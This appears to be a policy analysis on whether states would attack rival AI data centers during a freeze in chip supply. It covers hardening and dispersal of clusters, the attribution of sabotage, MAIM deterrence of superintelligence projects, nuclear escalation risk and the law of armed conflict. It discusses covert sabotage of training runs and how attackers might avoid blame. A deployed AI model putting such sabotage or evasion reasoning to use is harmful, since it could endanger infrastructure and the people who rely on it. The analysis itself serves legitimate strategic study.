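Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states can protect large clusters by burying them. They say an underground data center can take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be much harder than cooling a small installation. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the finished site, and a rival could sabotage it during the long construction.

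Building a cluster underground is estimated to take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, though the estimate comes without a worked calculation. Companies now build the largest surface sites in less than two years. If a surface site takes eighteen months, an underground one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. Even at the low end, a state that started digging on the first day of a three-year freeze would finish eighteen months after the freeze ended.

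Using old mines, bunkers and caves could save some of that time. Data centers already operate in such places in the United States, China and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. These sites show that underground computing is possible, but not that anyone could cool a gigawatt of accelerators there.

A state could protect its most urgent work by putting a small part of its computing capacity underground. A thousand copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need 8,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design works out to about 2.7 kilowatts per accelerator, so these would draw some 22 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of the power at the biggest site. If each copy handled 40 tasks at once, this would protect 40,000 AI workers. The much larger number of accelerators that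 the state needs for research and for its economy would still be exposed.

Building underground doesn't guarantee safety either. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and American bombers still disabled it in June 2025. They faced little resistance because Israel had already damaged Iran's air defenses. Bombers would find it much harder to reach a site far inside the United States or China.

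The United Arab Emirates is considering dispersal, hardening and air defense together. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometers. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that officials had begun revising the plan after Iran's attacks. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

Officials may build some of these facilities underground and put the most sensitive work, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. The first gigawatt, already under construction, will reportedly go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

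Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost, so the plan is weak evidence that protection on this scale is practical. It does show which measures a government takes seriously after an attack. Splitting the campus into ten equal sites would still leave large targets of 500 megawatts each, not far below the capacity of the fifth-largest AI data center in the world today.

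### What a freeze would change

While chips keep arriving, a company that spent a year digging tunnels instead of installing accelerators would fall badly behind. A freeze removes this conflict between protection and growth. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. With no new accelerators to buy, a company could spend much of that money on safer buildings, and the engineers who normally install new clusters would have time to work on them.

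A freeze would also weaken two of Hendrycks and colleagues' objections to building underground. They argue that the cost takes money away from chips, and that a buried site would be very hard to enlarge if its owner later needed ten times as many chips. Neither problem matters much when no one can get more chips. Their objections about time, cooling and sabotage would remain.

To disperse existing accelerators, the owner would have to switch them off and move them. Suppose a state has its whole stock in ten equal sites at the start of a three-year freeze and wants to spread it equally over a hundred. It can leave a tenth of the accelerators where they are and must move the other 90 percent. If each one it moves is out of use for two months, the state loses 1.8 months of its total computing.

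If a rival makes five successful strikes as soon as the move is complete, the strikes destroy 5 percent of the stock instead of 50 percent. Dispersal then saves 45 percent of the stock for the remaining 34 months, which equals about 15 months of computing by the whole stock. The move is worth making if the state thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 12 percent. If the attack would come halfway through the freeze, dispersal would save less, and the chance would have to be above about 22 percent.

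The real cost could be higher because some accelerators would break on the way, and the state could not replace them. The state would also need ninety more buildings with enough power and cooling. The move would take far longer than Yandex's relocation of three small supercomputers. A cautious owner would move the accelerators in batches, starting with those used for inference, which need no special network at the new site.

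### Would protection make an attack less likely?

Protecting clusters reduces what a state could gain by attacking to shrink its rival's share of a fixed stock of chips. Suppose two states can each destroy half of the other's accelerators. If both then disperse them so that only 5 percent are exposed, neither has much to gain from striking first.

One-sided protection is more dangerous. If state A exposes only 5 percent of its stock while B still exposes half, A could nearly double its lead by starting an exchange of attacks (0.95/0.5 = 1.9), and B would have good reason to fear that A might.

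Hendrycks and colleagues object to fortified clusters for a different reason. MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage, and a state that made its clusters safe from attack would escape that threat. Because even rumors of such a project could alarm rivals, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings not to build fortified clusters.

Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses. Each side was safer if both remained vulnerable, because a country with good defenses might have hoped to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left.

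The comparison with missile defense is only partly convincing. Nuclear strategists worried about defenses for cities but often welcomed protection for missiles, such as hardened silos, because an enemy then gained less by attacking first. Protecting accelerators that run hospitals, businesses and ordinary military work is more like hardening a silo, since it removes a reason to attack and leaves the rival's nuclear weapons as threatening as before. Burying one enormous training cluster is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because the owner may be trying to finish a decisive model that no one can stop.

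Rivals may be unable to tell these cases apart, since the same accelerators can do either kind of work. DiLoCo could allow a hundred ordinary-looking sites to train one model. These sites would look less threatening than a giant bunker, but inspectors would have a hundred places to check instead of ten. Transformer reports a similar worry that decentralized training would make it harder for governments to track who can train frontier models.

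Protection also takes time, and a rival that saw it coming would know that an attack would work better before it was finished. In Powell's model, this kind of shift in power leads to preventive war. Building a new underground site could leave the rival with this motive for the entire freeze, while moving accelerators into existing buildings might remove it within months.

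## Could an attacker avoid being identified?

A state can retaliate for an attack on its clusters only if it knows whom to blame, so an attacker that could stay unidentified would have much less to fear from damaging a rival's accelerators during a freeze. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. It involves determining whether the damage was an attack at all, who did it, and whether the victim can show this to allies, courts and its own public.

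*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* points out that people generally ask who is responsible only once they know that something malicious has happened. If engineers concluded that a cluster had failed on its own, no one would look for an attacker.

### How the answers differ by kind of attack

| Kind of attack | Was it an attack? | Who did it? | Can the victim show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Obvious | Usually clear from its path and wreckage | Usually |
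| Drone launched nearby | Obvious | Less clear, since many groups can get drones | Sometimes |
| Hired saboteur | Often clear | Police may catch the saboteur but not learn who paid | Rarely against a state |
| Insider | Often unclear at first | Few people had access, but one may have acted alone | Rarely against a state |
| Cyber operation | Possibly unclear for years | Intelligence agencies may know | Only by revealing some secrets |

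Even a missile strike can leave some doubt about who launched it. Outsiders could not tell whether American or Israeli forces had fired the missile that hit Bank Sepah's data center. The 2021 drone attack on the Karaj workshop left more doubt because no state claimed it, though many people suspected Israel.

States can also have others carry out attacks, a problem that *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines with hackers and that also arises with arson in Europe. In January 2026, German federal prosecutors charged a Ukrainian national with conspiracy to commit aggravated arson and with intelligence activity for sabotage (Generalbundesanwalt, *Indictment Filed for Conspiracy to Commit Arson and Espionage for Sabotage Purposes*, 2026). The second charge covers preparing sabotage on orders from abroad, but the nationality of the accused does not reliably show who gave those orders.

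Insiders deserve more attention than they usually get. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, found that insiders were the most common culprits in the few known cases of successful sabotage of industrial control systems. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to suspect an insider more strongly when an attack required knowledge that outsiders would struggle to get.

The most advanced states can now usually identify the machines a cyberattack came from. Finding out who ordered it is harder, and the first answer may be wrong. After hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, technical clues and an obvious motive pointed analysts to North Korea. American investigators, who had other intelligence, later attributed the attack to Russia with high confidence.

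### How sure a state has to be

Rid and Buchanan argue that attributing a cyberattack is a matter of degree, and that politics largely determines how far a government takes it. Many writers on cyberattacks used to treat attribution as a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. Investigators can often establish how an intrusion worked from the traces it left. They are less certain about who ordered it and why, because those answers depend more on judgment. The worse the damage, the more money and political capital a government will spend on attribution.

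On this view, governments decide for themselves when attribution is "good enough for action", and they don't need the proof a criminal court would require. Rid and Buchanan mention the abduction of three Israeli teenagers in June 2014, which led to a war in Gaza while the kidnappers' identity was still in dispute. They also describe an attack that disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012. In a speech two months later, the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, discussed the attack and, a few paragraphs on, Iran's cyber activities. He presented no evidence linking Iran to the attack, but the press widely understood him to be blaming Iran.

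A simple calculation shows why a government might act on less than proof. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, *H* the harm of leaving a real attack unanswered, and *W* the harm of punishing the wrong state. Responding is better than doing nothing if

*p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*).

If punishing the wrong state would be three times as harmful as leaving a real attack unanswered, a government should respond once it is more than 75 percent sure who was responsible. A government that feared losing its position in AI for three years might think inaction almost as harmful as a mistake, which would lower the threshold toward 50 percent. But mistakenly attacking a nuclear power could be so disastrous that only near certainty would justify a military response, while expelling diplomats would require much weaker evidence.

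Convincing others is a separate problem. Rid and Buchanan think governments should publish more of their evidence, because doing so makes them more credible and lets outside experts improve the analysis. But publication can expose how an intelligence agency got its information. The owner of a damaged cluster might have to reveal what it was training and how its security had failed. Outsiders would also know that a company has a reason to blame foreign saboteurs for its own mistakes.

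### How long attribution has taken

Stuxnet's makers stayed hidden for years. Security researchers discovered the software in June 2010, at least about two and a half years after its first version began circulating. Several companies and research institutes then worked out how different parts of it functioned. In June 2012, the *New York Times* reported, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had made it. Neither government has publicly admitted this.

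The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines on September 26, 2022, were obviously an attack, but publicly identifying who was behind them took much longer. Several Western countries first blamed Russia, and Russia blamed the United States and Britain, according to Newsday's *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). German prosecutors obtained their first known arrest warrant, for a Ukrainian, in June 2024, 21 months after the explosions (ABC News' *Germany reportedly issues 1st arrest warrant*).

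Investigators of the Nord Stream explosions found traces of military explosives on a rented yacht, and Polish border records led them to a passport photograph that experts matched to the suspected leader. In December 2025, Germany's highest criminal court called it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack, for reasons that included the type of explosive, the skill involved and the political motive (BGH, 2025, *StB 60/25*). In July 2026, 45 months after the explosions, prosecutors publicly said they believed Ukrainian state authorities had given the order (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). The suspect denies involvement, and Ukraine's prosecutor general denies that the country had any role (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

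So far the consequences have been legal and diplomatic. Germany has issued seven arrest warrants, and the first trial opened in October 2026. A Polish court refused to extradite another suspect. In Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026), a legal expert predicts that Germany would find it very hard to keep supporting Ukraine unconditionally if the court found the Ukrainian government responsible. Germany has strong reasons not to treat Ukraine as an enemy, so its response is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a rival.

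Ships have also damaged several cables and a gas pipeline in the Baltic Sea since 2023. Investigators usually found the ship quickly but struggled to establish whether the crew had done it deliberately.

| Ship | Date of damage | Latest outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear | October 2023 | Hong Kong dropped the main charge | 37 months |
| Eagle S | December 2024 | Finnish appeals court revived the case | 20 months |
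| Vezhen | January 2025 | Swedish prosecutors ruled out aggravated sabotage | About a week |
| Fitburg | December 2025 | Finnish court jailed two crew members | 10 months |

The ship *Newnew Polar Bear* damaged a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Finnish investigators recovered its anchor from the seabed, but the captain's lawyers said the damage was an accident. Mok (2026) reports in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* that prosecutors in Hong Kong, where the ship was registered, dropped the charge over the damage because they could not locate key witnesses. The captain and the shipping company received fines totaling about $700 for other offenses.

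In the *Eagle S* case, a Finnish appeals court ruled in August 2026 that breaking the cables was not a "maritime accident" and that Finland could try the ship's officers. The officers had already left the country (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

The *Fitburg* is the clearest case of intent. The ship dragged its anchor chain for about 130 kilometers, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaging two of the cables. The Helsinki court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg (Demokraatti, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta*, 2026). It concluded that the crew acted deliberately and lowered the anchor in Russian waters (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026).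 But the court did not establish that the Russian state was involved, and the verdict was not yet final (Савенко, *Приговор по делу Fitburg*, 2026).

### When a cluster fails without an attack

Accelerators fail so often in normal use that an owner could mistake covert damage for ordinary failures. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that permanently loses 5 percent of them a year would lose about 417 a month. If the failures were independent, the monthly count would typically vary by only about 20 by chance, so the owner would easily notice if losses doubled.

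A cluster's owner would have difficulty explaining a rise in chip losses. A bad batch of parts or a cooling problem can ruin many chips at once. In a freeze, losses might also double because spare parts had run out, and sabotage could cause the same number of losses. Owners of smuggled chips would find it especially hard to tell sabotage from ordinary failure, since they could hardly ask the manufacturer to examine the broken chips.

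Sabotage is even harder to recognize in a training run. A run may produce a disappointing model because someone tampered with it or because the researchers chose a method that didn't work. Without an identical run to compare it with, the company may never find out which happened.

Mistaking an ordinary failure for sabotage could be more dangerous than missing real sabotage. Suppose a country's clusters have 1,000 serious failures during a freeze, and saboteurs caused 20 of them. If investigators identify 90 percent of the sabotage but also wrongly suspect sabotage in 5 percent of the ordinary failures, they will report 18 real cases and 49 false ones. Only about 27 percent of their sabotage reports will be correct.

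Now suppose the country's leaders believe that saboteurs caused 200 of the 1,000 failures. They would expect 180 correct reports and 40 false ones, so they would think each report had an 82 percent chance of being right. That exceeds the 75 percent threshold from the earlier example, so they would respond, even though the investigators' evidence was the same. A widespread belief that a freeze makes clusters worth attacking could therefore lead to retaliation for attacks that never happened.

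Investigators can correct a mistaken suspicion of sabotage, as they did with the *Vezhen*. Swedish authorities seized the ship on suspicion of sabotaging an undersea cable, then released it after concluding that bad weather, faulty equipment and the crew's mistakes had caused the damage. But they had a ship and its crew to examine, and little to lose by waiting. A government that thought someone was destroying chips it could not replace might be less patient. It could reduce the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack by keeping detailed records of ordinary failures before a freeze began, so that investigators could compare later failures with them.

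### Would a larger attack be harder to disown?

The attacks that are easiest to deny tend to do the least damage. Stuxnet, for example, kept breakage close to the normal rate. An attack large enough to change national shares of compute would look nothing like normal wear, and the victim would put far more effort into investigating it.

Large-scale destruction rules out an accident, but it doesn't always expose the attacker. Nord Stream is the best example. Four bombs wrecked three of the system's four pipes, and as of December 2025 no one had repaired them. For 45 months, no one made a formal public accusation against the state that German prosecutors hold responsible. If an attack came at the start of a three-year freeze, an accusation that slow would come nine months after the freeze ended. The Saudi Aramco attack also did a great deal of damage without anyone proving in public who was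 responsible.

A large attack on AI clusters would be harder to deny than the Nord Stream sabotage, partly because it would involve more targets. The five largest American sites hold about 14 percent of the country's compute, so destroying 30 percent would mean hitting at least eleven sites. If each covert operation independently had a 20 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that at least one of eleven would do so is 91 percent. The true figure could be higher, because investigators could look for links between the operations, or lower, if the attacker was very good at all of them.

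An attack on AI clusters would also have fewer suspects than the Nord Stream sabotage. Several governments had disliked the pipelines, but only one or two states would gain much from destroying 30 percent of American compute. The United States would almost certainly suspect China at once. Suspicion based on motive could be wrong, though, since a third state might want the two to fight.

A victim can also respond long before anyone has publicly proved who carried out the attack. Iran blamed Israel for the 2021 blackout at Natanz and responded within a week by enriching uranium to a higher level. An attacker would be unwise to expect a victim to wait the years that prosecutors and courts need to prove a case.

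Some attackers would not want to stay anonymous. Sabotage under MAIM works only if the rival recognizes it, because a rival that blames a faulty chip will restart the training run. The attacker also needs to know whether the sabotage worked. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a regime based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if states could see a great deal of each other's AI projects.

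### Would AI help the investigator or the attacker?

Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence. It might help attackers develop cyberattacks that are very hard to trace, or flood the public with false information about who was responsible. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where satellites that detect launches and laboratories that analyze nuclear material make it hard for an attacker to escape blame.

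But AI could also help investigators, because much of their work is searching large amounts of data. Thousands of AI agents could compare failure records across every cluster in a country, looking for patterns that ordinary wear would not produce. This would help more with deciding whether there had been an attack than with finding out who ordered it, which may depend on an informant or an intercepted conversation. AI would also do little to disguise a missile strike.

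The attacker's advantage is probably greatest when the victim has to convince others who was responsible. AI can already produce convincing fake recordings and documents, so a guilty government could dismiss real evidence as fake, and an innocent one might struggle to disprove a forgery. A victim that was sure who attacked it might then respond without being able to justify the response to its allies.

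Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that technically stronger states are better at hiding their own operations and uncovering those of others. If AI improves both abilities, the state with more compute would probably benefit most. During a freeze, it would then be harder for China to attack American clusters secretly than for the United States to attack Chinese ones secretly.

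## Would deterrence, escalation risk or law hold a state back?

A state that expects its rival to work out who attacked it must also consider how the rival will respond. Most published work on deterring attacks on AI data centers concerns MAIM, a proposal to use the threat of sabotage to discourage bids for AI dominance. A chip freeze would give states another reason to attack, which could weaken that threat.

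### The MAIM proposal

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state that controlled it alone might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate everyone else, perhaps even by overcoming nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not its owner can control the AI. They also have the means, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide or protect. A state that understood this might not make a bid for dominance, because it would expect sabotage.

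They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

A state would escalate in steps, first spying on the rival's project and then perhaps sabotaging it covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any step. Under the proposal, states would make this safer by discussing their limits, allowing inspections and building data centers far from cities.

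The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival finishes a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is not very reassuring, since years of sabotage only slowed Iran, and the bombing that followed hit a country with no nuclear weapons.

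Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it hold.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then attacks, delaying American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

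Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as proposed. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance of an effective attack, which matters more to a cluster's owner. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use missiles than cyberattacks, so most of that 42 percent presumably involves cyberattacks or covert sabotage. The figures are one analyst's judgments, and Delaney gives reasons to doubt each. Chinese leaders may dismiss talk of decisive AI as speculation, and may find it hard to order attacks that seem logical in theory. American hawks could regard backing down as weakness, even though most of the public would rather avoid a nuclear war than win an AI race.

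### The critics and the reply

Several critics say that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a point at which a rival's progress would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a strike. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors stopping advanced AI development much earlier, argues that drawing the line at fully automated research would be dangerously late. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that little time might separate acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, from a decisive advantage.

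Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. No one has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. The example supports their point, but everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas companies automate their research gradually and in private. Two governments could therefore honestly disagree about whether a rival had crossed the line.

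Governments may also misjudge how far a rival's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centers is an unreliable way to measure progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because much of the improvement came from better algorithms. The United States might also see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. If each side feared that the other might attack because of bad information, each would be tempted to attack first.

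Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need the threat to get them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. They may be right in the long run, but until inspections began, governments would be making threats based on the poor information that worries the critics.

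MIRI's other main objection is that the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter a state. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotage is a form of denial, but MIRI expects it only to delay a project, which may not discourage a state that hopes for permanent dominance. A stronger threat would have to involve punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made the related point that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, since giving it up would lose it just as surely.

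In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a good argument that MAIM would slow a race, but a weaker argument that it would prevent one. They still doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences.

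In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, questions whether the threat is credible at all. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hundreds seems too high, since destroying even 30 percent of American compute might take only dozens of strikes. But they would all hit American soil, which is reason enough to doubt that Chinese leaders would order them.

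Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state gains complete dominance. If so, governments following MAIM would threaten war over ambiguous signs, which the RAND critics called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their own harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience.

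Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear attribution and assured retaliation that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage stops a project no matter who did it. This is a fair answer about stopping the project, but it doesn't address how the victim might respond, and fear of that response could deter the saboteur.

### Why a freeze weakens the bargain

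A freeze strengthens MAIM's threat in one respect. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop AI development, partly because the owner could rebuild its data centers. During a three-year freeze, the owner could replace the buildings but not the accelerators, so sabotage that destroyed the accelerators would do more than delay the project.

A threat works only if the threatened state can avoid attack by complying. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state can do so by stopping its dangerous AI project. A state that wants a larger share of a fixed stock of chips has no such bargain to offer, because it gains from destroying its rival's accelerators whatever they are running.

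Suppose a state would gain *G* by continuing its project and would lose *L* if its rival attacked. The rival attacks with probability *p* if the project continues and *q* if it stops. Stopping is the better choice only if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *G*.

Suppose a state gains 40 (*G*) by continuing, would lose 100 (*L*) in an attack, and faces a 60 percent chance of attack (*p*) if it continues. If stopping cuts that chance to 5 percent, it avoids an expected loss of 55, which is more than the gain of 40, so the state should stop. If the rival wants to destroy the chips anyway and the chance of attack after stopping (*q*) is 30 percent, stopping avoids an expected loss of only 30, so the state should continue. A freeze also raises *L*, since lost chips can't be replaced, which makes stopping more attractive. But if the rival is equally likely to attack either way, a higher *L* gives the state no reason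 to stop.

The rival could offer another bargain, such as sparing the clusters if their owner handed over some accelerators or switched some off. This would be harder to agree on than canceling a future project, because giving up running machines is more painful and the rival could come back with another demand. Both sides would face Fearon's commitment problem, since neither could be sure the other would keep the deal.

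The victim of a first strike might not know whether its rival wanted to interrupt one training run or permanently change each country's share of compute. If it expected more strikes, it would have reason to hit back immediately, even if the attacker had planned to stop.

### If the freeze began with a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the most obvious cause of a long freeze in chip supply, and it might also remove some of the usual restraints on attacking a rival's clusters. Delaney remarks that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

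Hypothetical changes to Delaney's estimates can illustrate the effect. Suppose a war raised the chance that China would attack effectively from 60 to 80 percent, but cut the chance that the United States would back down from 60 to 30 percent because it was already fighting. The overall chance of an effective attack would rise from 42 to 56 percent, while the chance that MAIM worked would fall from 25 to 17 percent. War could therefore make attacks more likely and deterrence less likely to work.

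On the other hand, a country at war has more urgent targets. Sinking a ship or damaging an air base could affect the fighting within days, while destroying a data center might have its greatest effect a year or two later. Both governments would also have a strong reason to confine the war to the area around Taiwan. If an earthquake or embargo had frozen the chip supply instead, there would be no fighting and the usual restraints would remain.

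### Retaliating against clusters or something else

The United States could respond to a Chinese attack by destroying clusters in China, but it has far more compute to lose. An attack that destroyed 30 percent of the American stock would eliminate about twice as much compute as China has in total, so the United States could not inflict an equal loss even by destroying every accelerator in China.

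Retaliation in kind can still deter China to some extent, because China could lose all its AI compute while the United States kept 70 percent. As in the earlier exchange of attacks, the outcome depends on the fraction of each stock that the other side can destroy.

The threat of losing its own clusters would do little to deter a state with almost no compute. Yandex's three supercomputers are so small that an American threat to destroy them would hardly affect Russia's decision. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such states might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. A freeze would make it even harder for Russia to catch up. But if Russia only wanted to improve its relative position in compute, it would have little reason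 to attack, because destroying American clusters would help China far more.

To deter a state without valuable clusters, the victim would have to threaten something else, such as its warships, ports, power stations or foreign trade. Mazarr wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate. That would let it choose a target the attacker values, but states have no agreed way to compare the loss of a data center with the loss of a port, so each side might think its own response proportionate and the other's an escalation. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that even the first attack might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

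Wildeford and Delaney mention a tougher option, in which the United States promises massive retaliation in advance. Making the promise public would make it harder for the government to do nothing after an attack. But China might not believe that the United States would risk its cities to avenge data centers, and if China attacked anyway, American leaders would have to choose between humiliation and a much larger war.

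An attacker could lower the risk by striking a rival's clusters in a third country. Cloud computing makes such strikes more likely, because a state's armed forces may rely on data centers abroad. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that attacks on these sites could spread a conflict into neutral states. But clusters abroad are less useful targets for a country trying to reduce American compute, because most American accelerators are in the United States.

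### The risk of nuclear war

The biggest reason not to attack clusters in the United States or China is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be riskier, because the country under attack might not know whether an incoming long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead and would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

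A small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large gain. If an attacker would lose *N* in a nuclear war and gain *V* from a successful attack, the attack is worthwhile only if the added chance of nuclear war is below about *V*/*N*. Suppose *N* is a thousand times *V* when chip deliveries are normal. The attacker should then accept an added chance of no more than about 0.1 percent. By the earlier estimate, a complete three-year freeze makes the attack about three and a half times as valuable, which raises the limit to about 0.35 percent.

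A leader who put the risk at 0.2 percent would therefore attack during a freeze but not before it, while one who put it at 1 percent would not attack in either case. No one can estimate such a risk to a fraction of a percent, and a cautious leader would probably use the highest plausible estimate.

The result changes if the attacker thinks its rival is about to gain complete dominance. Preventing that could seem almost as important as avoiding nuclear war, so *V*/*N* might be close to one. MAIM concerns this situation. A freeze alone would rarely raise the stakes so high, since a state can live with a stable disadvantage in chips for three years. The greatest danger would be a freeze during which a state also feared a decisive software breakthrough by its rival.

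Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are the best evidence against relying on nuclear deterrence to protect AI clusters. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit data centers deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Russia had already invaded Ukraine and had few conventional attacks left to threaten. China and the United States would both start with far more to lose. Losing a third of American compute would also be much more serious than Russia's loss of some taxi bookings, cloud services and old accelerators.

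### What the law of armed conflict allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. This goes far beyond the usual meaning of an armed attack. A state that bombed its rival's clusters only to increase its own share of the world's chips would have an even weaker claim to self-defense.

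Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started it. Under that law, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and no one may deliberately attack a civilian object. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

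Just Security applies this test to data centers in its analysis of Iran's strikes on Amazon. A data center makes an effective contribution if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI. Belonging to a company with a Pentagon contract is not enough, because the particular site has to serve the armed forces. Only current or planned military use counts, so a cluster that finished training a military model last year and is now used to answer customers' questions would be a civilian object.

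The advantage from an attack need not be immediate, but it cannot be speculative. A state would find it hard to defend destroying a commercial cluster to leave the enemy's forces short of computing in two years, unless it had good reason to think those forces would use the cluster. Planned military use has to be almost certain, so a government's general power to requisition commercial accelerators would probably not make every cluster a lawful target, though an order to take over a specific site might make that site one.

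Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure whether a site is military must treat it as civilian. That rules out bombing a data center to find out, so the explanation Iranian media gave for the strikes counts against Iran.

### Clusters with both civilian and military users

Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), published at the US Military Academy, points out that the law has no "dual-use" category, though people often use the term for data centers with both civilian and military users. If part of a building meets the test for a military objective, the building is one. States and lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian parts.

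Under the proportionality rule, even an attack on a military objective is illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a building holds 100,000 accelerators, of which 5,000 run models for military intelligence. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military, so damage to the other 95,000 accelerators would not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the attacker must count that damage, and must use a less destructive method if one would work. A cyber operation that disabled only the 5,000 military accelerators might be such a method.

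The United States has most of the world's AI compute and keeps much of it in commercial clouds that its armed forces also use. An enemy that struck one of these clusters could cite American doctrine to justify the attack.

Lawyers have also not settled whether lost computing services count as harm if no one is hurt and nothing else breaks. Inconvenience clearly doesn't count, so a day without taxi or banking apps would not make an attack disproportionate. Deaths after a hospital lost its systems would count if the attacker could have foreseen them. But such deaths are hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services depend on a particular data center.

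If a freeze prevented the enemy's forces from replacing their accelerators, destroying them would offer a greater military advantage. On the Red Cross view, destroying irreplaceable civilian accelerators might also count as more serious harm. The law has no rule for weighing the advantage against the harm, so governments would probably reach the answers that suited them.

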